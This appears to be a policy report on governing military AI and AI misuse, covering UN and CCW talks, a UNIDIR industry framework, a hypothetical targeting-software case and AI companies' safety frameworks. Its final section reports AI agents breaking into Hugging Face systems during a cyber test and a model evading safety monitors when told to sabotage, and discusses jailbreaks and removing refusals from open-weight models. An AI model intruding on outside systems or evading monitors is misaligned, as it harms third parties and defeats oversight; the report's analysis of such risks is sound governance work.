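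Irma Arguello, founder of the Argentine foundation NPSGLOBAL, recommends in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* (2026) that states investigate suppliers of military AI and make sure they can audit a system before they buy it. Arguello also warns that imported AI can leave a state dependent on its supplier, and offers five questions to ask before signing a contract. A ministry could use this advice at once, whereas Privacy International's moratorium needs many governments to agree.

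The ideas raised at the meeting still had to reach the First Committee. Resolution 80/58 asked UNODA to give the committee a written factual summary in autumn 2026. Such a summary can record a suggestion to audit suppliers, but it cannot recommend that states do so. A government would have to put the idea into a draft resolution. South Korea's ambassador had asked states to spend the months after June thinking about next steps.

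No known resolution clearly takes up the June proposals. The committee did address autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the June exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum on military AI, but they expect difficulty because several initiatives already overlap and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

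### Observers and consensus at the CCW

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision, whether on a treaty, the agenda or the rules of procedure. Observers have long been able to speak at its meetings, but a state can hold up a meeting until the others agree to restrict the observers.

Russia has repeatedly objected to observers taking part in the talks. The 2024 annual meeting went ahead only informally after Russia demanded limits on observers, according to *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. An earlier annual meeting also ended informally, with states negotiating the outcome entirely behind closed doors.

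In November 2026 Russia's main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia's conditions would have required all observers to speak in one block at the end of the day and avoid political remarks. If any state complained that an observer had made a political remark, the whole block would stop. An EU remark about Ukraine could therefore have prevented a Red Cross lawyer from speaking about targeting.

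Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto", and the United Kingdom objected that the end-of-day slot implied observers had nothing to add. The United States also criticised the conditions, although it shared Russia's opposition to binding rules. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting their agendas. When the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

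The conference eventually turned to a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The group campaigns for a treaty, and a state that is open to negotiating has not promised to sign anything. But if all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members, enough to win most kinds of majority vote.

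The consensus rule let Russia and the United States gradually weaken the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft by 3:30.

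States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to decide later whether it will be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. Løvold, whose newsletter openly favours a treaty, considers the result a victory for Russia and the United States. The Swiss view has some merit because the expert group now has to produce a text, but either Russia or the United States can still block that text in 2028.

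Better speaking rights probably would not have changed this result. Observers made their case in public statements, and many governments agreed with them. States that already knew the observers' arguments weakened the text during closed-door drafting, in which observers had no part.

Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate outside the existing talks. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, inspired partly by the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States that wanted rules could then write them without a Russian or American veto and include outsiders in the drafting. But the treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so a Norwegian company might have to stop work on a weapon that an American competitor could keep selling.

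### Whether outsiders improve the talks

Companies and academics can tell diplomats how a rule would work in practice. Suppose states want an operator to approve every strike an AI system suggests. An engineer can explain how many suggestions the system produces in an hour, what the operator sees on the screen, and whether there is time to check anything. If the operator has only ten seconds for each suggestion, approval may mean little more than pressing a button, and a negotiator who does not know this could agree to a rule that protects nobody.

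Defence officials also have such knowledge. In A Coruña, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, argued that even conventional weapons no longer fit the rule that a human must trigger them. Ong wants more defence officials in UN talks because they will use military AI and set policy on it. They would make the discussion more practical, but they also tend to want the technology, and Ong acknowledges that defence establishments in a hurry to adopt it find restrictions unpalatable.

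Commercial interests are a more obvious problem. HAVELSAN and ideaForge both supply armed forces, and the governments attending might be their customers. UNODA's agenda also invited industry to "showcase applied use cases" that strengthen peace and security, which comes close to offering a sales opportunity. UNODA reduced the risk in the procurement session by putting ideaForge's speaker alongside a lawyer and a university engineer, who could question a supplier's claims. It could also ask all speakers to declare their military contracts and funding, since a professor's affiliation does not show who pays for their research.

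The timetable gives limited support to another worry, that outsiders crowd out poorer states. Sessions 2 to 8 lasted 600 minutes in total. If each of the 17 speakers took ten minutes, they used 170 minutes, leaving more than two-thirds of the time for the floor. Governments' opening remarks put more pressure on the timetable. UNODA asked governments to keep these to three minutes, but even at that length 40 delegations would have filled the two-hour first session, leaving no time for the introductions.

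Staff and money probably matter more than speaking time. Microsoft has a director of digital diplomacy, while a small country may have two or three diplomats in Geneva covering every UN body there. According to NDTV, India's ambassador asked at the June meeting for fair access to AI for developing countries and warned against a technological divide. Independent outsiders can help countries that lack expertise. For example, a defence ministry without AI specialists could take Arguello's five questions into a meeting with a supplier, and would have less reason to rely on the supplier's own advice.

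Including companies and academics can also make a weak text look stronger than it is. REAIM presents its mix of participants as what makes it distinctive, and a company can advertise its attendance without accepting any duty in *Pathways to Action*. The chemical industry's support in 1989 meant more because producers were agreeing to a ban that would open their own plants to inspectors. To make its support for REAIM similarly meaningful, a company could promise to test its military products as paragraph 15 recommends and let an outside body check the results.

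Participants can still criticise the outcome. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots criticised the CCW decision as soon as states adopted it. Companies may find this harder because the governments they criticise could be their customers. The organisers could make outsiders' influence easier to judge by publishing written proposals alongside successive drafts. Readers could then see whether a company had asked to add or remove a testing requirement, and which government had agreed.

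## The UN institute's framework for companies that supply military AI

At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, where states asked little of industry, UNIDIR launched a project to develop a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR is developing the framework with the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). It will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies.

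### What the framework is for and how far it has got

UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the project's web page, describes two purposes. The framework would give companies a common baseline for designing, testing and maintaining military AI, and give governments a clearer idea of what to expect when they buy it. For example, a small defence ministry could ask suppliers whether they follow the guidelines instead of writing its own from scratch.

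The project's scope is still unclear. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that when UNIDIR consulted states in 2025, some participants asked whether "military AI" included the ordinary cloud services and office software that armies buy. The answer matters a great deal to a company like Microsoft, which sells the same products to armies and schools.

UNIDIR wants governments, regional organisations, civil society, academics and companies to write the framework together. It names three contributors: Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have asked not to be listed. Contributors do not have to endorse or follow the result. UNIDIR (2026) reports that just before the launch, the three named contributors joined other companies at a closed-door meeting, where they discussed how customers might misuse military AI, what evidence of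 safety was missing, and whether the framework was useful at this point.

UNIDIR said in its announcement that February that the framework "sets out" guidelines, which suggests a finished document. But in June, Afina and Mannsperger (2026) described it in the UNIDIR report *Benchmark I* as still "to be developed". UNIDIR's project page, last updated in August, calls it "proposed" and gives no draft or timetable. Khotcholava (2026) was still making the case for it on 28 October in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*.

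SIPRI is working on the same problem separately. In September 2026, it held a two-day closed dialogue on how states and companies could support the lawful development and use of military AI (SIPRI, 2026).

### The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics

The framework builds on the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR and Microsoft launched in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, though some others prefer not to be listed.

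| Background | Members | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | Microsoft (2), Advai, Cassi AI, Fujitsu, Hitachi America |
| Governments | 3 | Dutch foreign ministry, Kenyan defence ministry, Diplomatic Academy of Russia |
| UN bodies | 3 | UNIDIR (2), OHCHR |
| Universities, research institutes and others | 14 | Including Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Royal United Services Institute and the Red Cross |

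The categories are approximate because several members have more than one job. The Fujitsu employee, for instance, also works for the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. All three named contributors to the framework therefore already had people in RAISE.

The membership is unusual because it includes both Chinese and Russian academics and employees of Western and Japanese companies. They can work on practical problems such as ambiguous vocabulary. Afina and Mannsperger report that confusion persisted in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts because one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". A company that promised "safety" in a contract might then mean protection from accidents, while its customer expected protection from hackers.

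RAISE has mostly produced discussion and recommendations. Its first meeting led to a 2024 study naming six priorities: shared knowledge, trust, the human role, data, managing systems throughout their life, and the risk of destabilisation. UNIDIR has since held two conferences in Geneva under the RAISE name, in March 2025 and June 2026. The work depends on donors. At a 2025 session, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences raised the difficulty of funding platforms like RAISE, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

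### Human rights due diligence for a targeting supplier

UNIDIR also plans to draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. The principles create no new legal obligations. OHCHR's B-Tech project works out how the principles apply to technology companies.

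A company should first adopt a public policy, approved at its most senior level, that commits it to respecting human rights. It should then carry out due diligence continuously by assessing possible harm, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works, and telling people outside the company what it has done. In wartime it should also respect international humanitarian law, which allows armies to attack enemy fighters but forbids them to target civilians.

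A hypothetical company with 60 employees makes software that marks possible fighters in drone video. It trained the software on footage from a war in which 95 of every 100 people carrying rifles were fighters. An army in another country now wants to buy the software. Herders there carry rifles to protect their cattle, and only 20 of every 100 people carrying rifles are fighters.

**Assess.** The company should look for harm to anyone its product might affect, including people who will never be its customers. UNIDIR's study of the first RAISE meeting, *A Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Priority Areas* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), warns that carrying a weapon means different things in different cultures. A routine accuracy test could easily miss this. The software might recognise rifles equally well in both countries, but if it labels everyone with a rifle a fighter, it will be wrong about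 5 people in 100 in the first country and 80 in 100 in the second. The company would need to talk to people who know the area, and preferably to herders.

**Act.** Suppose the engineers change the software so that it marks someone as a fighter only if it also detects hostile behaviour. Out of 100 armed people, it now marks 22, of whom 18 are fighters and 4 are herders. The army may object that it misses 2 fighters, and 4 wrong labels in 22 are still too many for an operator to trust the software without checking. The company could replace the label "fighter" with "armed person, status unknown", train operators on the error rate, and refuse to deliver the product until the army has tested it locally.

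The company's responsibilities then depend on its part in the harm. If it knew about the herders and shipped the old version anyway, it would probably be contributing to their deaths, so it should stop contributing and help provide a remedy. If the army deliberately used sound software to attack civilians, the company might only be linked to the harm through its product. It should then use whatever influence it has, such as control over updates. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether a sudden withdrawal would endanger more people.

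**Track.** The company needs to know how often the software is wrong in use, but the army may classify that information. Access to error reports is easier to secure in the original contract than after a strike goes wrong. OHCHR staff at UNIDIR's 2025 conference suggested keeping records for post-incident reviews and setting a procedure for reporting misuse, according to Afina and Mannsperger.

**Communicate.** The company could publish its testing method and give the detailed results to the army's lawyers. The Guiding Principles allow for legitimate commercial secrecy, but outsiders cannot judge a company's precautions if it tells them nothing.

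If four herders die because of an error the company should have fixed, their families should be able to complain and get a remedy. This is the hardest part to carry out, because the families may never learn that software was involved, and the army may be the only one who knows who the families are.

Due diligence requires more than checking that a sale is legal, because the company has to keep looking for harm after the sale. It also requires legal knowledge that many engineers lack. Participants in the 2025 consultations asked whether developers knew enough, or anything at all, about the law that binds their military customers.

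### What governments want from suppliers

The 2024 study is better evidence of what specialists recommend than of what states want. Most participants at the Bellagio meeting came from industry and research, with only "select government representatives", according to UNIDIR's summary of the study. The participants wanted states to give companies reasons to comply with agreed norms, and experts to translate legal duties into technical requirements that engineers could use. They also wanted purchasing guidelines that continued to apply after the sale. One neglected danger was that an army or company might dispose of an old system by passing it to a careless new owner.

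The 2025 consultations, which UNIDIR ran for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, reflect governments' own views more closely. Officials met in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and companies, academics and civil society joined a separate roundtable afterwards in four of the five cities. Most of the states expected that they would buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it. The table applies some of the requests in Afina's report to the targeting company.

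| Request | Raised by | What the targeting company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge during and after the sale | States | Teach the army's staff to test and maintain the software |
| Use data that reflect local conditions | States | Retrain the software on footage that includes armed herders |
| Set baseline expectations for suppliers | States | Offer every customer the same minimum tests |
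| Explain tests, data sources and any artificial data | Round-table participants | Give error rates for each region instead of one average |
| Prevent sales of the same system to adversaries | Round-table participants | Accept a contract clause listing countries it will not supply |

The last request is the most awkward for companies because they would lose customers. Participants recognised that such clauses would have to be decided case by case. A clause that protects one buyer could also prevent a neighbouring country from getting a useful defensive system.

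Many governments asked for more contact with the companies but were also wary of them. A significant number worried about losing sovereignty, and participants from West Asia and the Middle East pointed to the growing power of large technology companies. A Dutch defence official had said at the Geneva conference in March that a ministry has less control when private companies own most of its critical digital infrastructure.

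Participants also said that large technology companies often had some programme on privacy or responsible AI, while specialised defence companies might have neither the practice nor the staff. Neither group had an authoritative guide to applying the law and agreed principles, so each company set its own standard. This is a good argument for a framework, but the evidence comes from the institute that is writing one. The consultation report's acknowledgements also list Michael Karimian, a Microsoft director who belongs to RAISE, among those who gave support, reviews or suggestions.

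### Companies writing their own rules

Regulatory capture happens when businesses shape a rule that should restrain them so that it serves their own interests. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines this danger in international talks on military AI and suggests how states can reduce it while still working with companies.

Microsoft's position shows why the concern is reasonable. It helped launch RAISE, funds the UNIDIR programme that runs it, and contributes to the framework. UNIDIR (2026) announced that Microsoft also co-sponsored the June 2026 conference. Several governments fund the programme too, and these ties don't show that Microsoft has changed a recommendation. But a large company can gain from rules without weakening them. If the framework called for paperwork that cost $500,000 a year, Microsoft could easily afford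 it, while the 60-person targeting company might have to give up a product.

UNIDIR mainly replies that nobody can write workable rules without the people who build the systems. Its co-deputy head called their involvement from the outset "absolutely indispensable", according to UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025). Karimian has argued that companies are especially well placed to spot risks early in development. UNIDIR also stresses that companies are only one of the groups drafting the text, and that it will be based on international law.

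The argument from expertise is convincing about technical matters, as it is in the UN talks. But the targeting company's engineers have no special authority to decide how many mistaken labels are acceptable. A company that stands to win the contract should not make that decision. UNIDIR has not explained who will settle such disagreements. A company can also press for softer wording without promising to follow even the softened version.

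The list of contributors also has gaps, naming no Chinese company and none of the newer start-ups that specialise in weapons software. The unnamed contributors may include some, and UNIDIR is still inviting more contributors. Comand AI, a French start-up that makes software for military commanders, did speak at the 2025 conference.

At the same conference, Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia warned that states left out of writing rules have the motive and the standing to challenge them later. The same is probably true of companies. Chinese companies may also hesitate to sign on to a text that an American company is helping to write. China's disarmament ambassador told the conference that Western export controls had damaged trust. Academics from Beijing cannot make commitments for Chinese manufacturers.

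UNIDIR's description of the framework also does not mention anyone who would check whether companies follow it. Yet Afina and Persi Paoli had recommended monitoring and enforcement in 2024, along with "direct consequences" for irresponsible behaviour. Some participants in the 2025 consultations hoped that market pressure would help enforce responsible behaviour. If enough companies explained how they developed their systems responsibly, customers might come to expect this and avoid companies that did not.

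Checking is difficult but possible. Joon Baek of Columbia University pointed out at the 2025 conference that AI, unlike nuclear activity, leaves no physical trace that outsiders can detect, so inspectors need access to the system. Rival states are unlikely to give each other such access, but a company that wants to sell to an army has a much stronger reason to give it to the buyer's experts.

### The code for private security companies

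An earlier code for companies that supply armed guards shows how voluntary rules can gain some force. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater shot dead Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square, 17 of them by the Iraqi government's count. A year later, after work led by Switzerland and the Red Cross, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which set out their legal duties and good practices when dealing with such companies.

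In November 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which companies had helped to write. It restricts when guards may use force and requires companies to vet and train them. By 2013 more than 700 companies had signed, but no outside body yet checked what they did.

That changed in September 2013, when the International Code of Conduct Association was set up in Geneva. The association certifies and monitors its members and handles complaints. Companies, governments and civil society groups each have four of the twelve seats on its board, so companies cannot outvote the other two groups combined. About 135 companies joined at the start, less than a fifth of those that had signed the code. Some of the others may have been too small to justify the fees, but the drop suggests that many were less willing to be monitored than to sign the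 code.

Customers gave the code most of its force, because companies that ignored it could lose work. The US State Department announced in 2013 that it expected to require membership in the association for its main contract to protect diplomats. The United Nations required armed security companies it hired to sign the code. A Swiss law that took effect in 2015 required the same of companies providing security services abroad from Switzerland. But the US Defense Department relied on a separate management standard, so companies could work for it without joining the association.

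The association's heaviest penalty is expulsion, which does not matter to a company whose customers never asked it to join. The Russian mercenary group Wagner stayed outside the code, and African governments still hired it. UN investigators and human rights groups accused its fighters of killing civilians there. A military AI code would have the same weakness with any supplier whose main customer does not care about the code.

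UNIDIR could borrow the equal division of seats, the certification and the complaints procedure, and leave it to governments to make membership a condition of their contracts. The complaints procedure would need the most adaptation. Witnesses to a shooting can often identify the guards' employer from a uniform or a vehicle, but the herders' families could not tell which company to complain about unless the army or the supplier disclosed whose software had marked their relatives.

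## What AI companies promise about misuse of civilian products

A company that sells targeting software to an army knows its customer, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell chatbots and coding tools to the general public, and any user might ask for help with a cyberattack or a poison. Large AI companies have responded by publishing policies, called safety frameworks, on how they test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and what they do about the results. Anthropic (2023) published one of the first in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by May 2026. OpenAI published its own in December 2023.

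### How OpenAI tests and limits a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each type of ability.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment |
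| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

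OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model may improve only a little on the previous one, so comparing successive models could miss the total increase.

The framework has no threshold for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document of May 2026 written to meet European and Californian rules, explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The companion document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes any single incident that kills more than 50 people. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as severe harm under the companion document but not necessarily under the framework.

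Testing usually begins with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that software can mark automatically. Specialists in a field such as biosecurity write the questions, which range from undergraduate level to little-known research. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, a model it was preparing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

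Companies also use red-teaming, in which people or other AI systems play the attacker. This can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions misses, but it takes time and depends on the testers' imagination. Boulanin and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers checked whether two early models would produce malware and misleading political content. After release, users wanted racist role-play and spam for a dubious medical product. Testing for weapons-related misuse is especially difficult because some specialists' security clearances forbid them to use what they know.

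OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

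So the rule about halting development led to a partial and fairly short pause. The rule's wording allows this, because OpenAI can resume once it has specified adequate safeguards, and it decides what is adequate. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. The commentary was also fairly relaxed about misuse of models offered through an online service, since the company would probably notice small-scale misuse and could withdraw the model before anything worse happened. That argument is less reassuring now that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, because the first attack anyone notices may already be large.

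OpenAI trains its Astra model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate software that looks for cyber abuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A persistent attacker could still succeed against a model with a refusal rate of 91.5%. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts would give the attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If OpenAI closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to 23%. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may catch a request that the model accepts, but the example shows why companies monitor accounts in addition to training models to refuse.

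Access limits are another barrier to misuse. OpenAI released Astra to the public but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Defenders are due to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. Filters have a similar drawback because they often block harmless requests that contain suspicious words.

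Monitoring takes a lot of computing power and may become less effective. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Some of this monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

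### What governments have added

OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, and any company can weaken its own policy without permission. Governments have therefore sought commitments of their own.

| Commitment | Who signed | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Open to any developer of advanced AI | Companies report on themselves | Criticism |
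| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | No official body | Criticism |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others | European Commission | Possible fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |
| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | No penalty |

The G7 code asks companies to state publicly what their systems can do and where people should not use them. It also asks them to protect models from hackers and disloyal staff, and to label AI-generated content where technically possible. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow the code, but nobody inspects the companies to check that the reports are true.

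At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later. In November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were missing from the list nine months after the deadline.

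The EU code has the most legal force, although it is voluntary. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, can show in another way that it complies with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

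The European Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules when Boulanin and colleagues wrote that no financial penalties were attached to the code. It gained that power in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, since breaking the code is not an offence in itself. California also has a binding law on frontier AI. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

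Several countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and France, have set up national institutes for AI safety or security. Their technical staff can test models, sometimes before release, and some institutes can draw on classified knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. But Britain's institute depends on companies for early access to models and cannot stop a release.

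The United States has otherwise relied on companies' promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them the following year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord followed a series of incidents in which companies' models broke into outside systems during tests.

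*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee both. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

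The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold the first board review by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

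Under the accord's schedule, an auditor could start work a month before the company has standards to audit. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors follow common accounting rules and can be penalized for a careless audit. The accord would be more convincing if the signatories agreed on a shared test and published the auditors' findings.

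### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made commitments to the Biden administration. The researchers wrote a detailed marking scheme for the eight commitments and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

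The low score on security is hard to interpret because a company that has excellent defences but says nothing about them would score the same as a company with none. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. Either way, outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies based on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In its *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025, which covered 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D−. These grades cover much more than misuse. On misuse specifically, the summer 2025 edition found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google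 DeepMind) reported substantial testing for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, marked twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria, many taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave scores between 8% and 35%. These scores measure the strength of a company's promises, whereas the study by Wang and colleagues measures the evidence that the company keeps them. A company that promised little and reliably did it could therefore score badly with SaferAI but well in the other study.

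Companies sometimes report their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and few companies publish their failures in this way. But Anthropic found the failures itself, judged how serious they were and then relaxed the rule, with no outsider able to object.

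Competition also affects what companies promise. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which is the same choice that Alpha and Beta face. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists filters, access controls and security among the protections that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do. These protections apply to models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

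### How much to publish about the tests

Most published frameworks describe tests in general terms. Independent experts want to know what companies test, how they do it and how the results affect decisions. At a closed meeting with Boulanin and colleagues, representatives of several large companies replied that too much detail could show attackers how to get past the safeguards. They preferred to share the details with each other and with government institutes.

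The companies coordinate mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Only companies that have developed advanced general-purpose models can join. The forum works on safety research and common practices and publishes short papers on its members' methods. It has acknowledged that thresholds are hard to define, such as the point at which a model "significantly" helps someone make a biological weapon.

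The companies' concern is justified for some details. A list of the exact questions in a biological weapons test would show an attacker which knowledge matters, and a description of what triggers a filter would help people avoid it. The concern is much less convincing for information that doesn't make a model easier to attack, such as how many specialists tested it, for how many hours, what score would have delayed the release, or whether managers overruled the safety staff. Companies could publish this information and give the sensitive details to an institute or auditor, who could report whether they support the company's conclusion.

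Companies' terms of service also often make it risky or practically impossible for independent researchers to red-team a released model. Companies could allow this testing by researchers who report flaws privately, which would take little effort and reveal nothing to attackers.

An executive order of June 2026 led to a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine new AI models before release. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the scheme (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The case for publishing is strong, because without the details the public cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding examination or an easy one.

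### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards on Astra work only because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI can check who is asking, limit the number of requests, filter answers and close accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it privately, so its maker can't see the requests and has no account to close. The user can leave out the filters, which are usually separate programs. Refusals are part of the model, but a user with some technical skill can often remove them by training the model a little more.

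Developers of open-weight models therefore have to limit their models' dangerous abilities before release, for example by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Leaving it out may reduce those abilities less than a developer hopes. In a hypothetical example, a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 80% if trained on everything available. Leaving out material about cyberattacks lowers the new model's score to 70%, which is still far above the previous model's.

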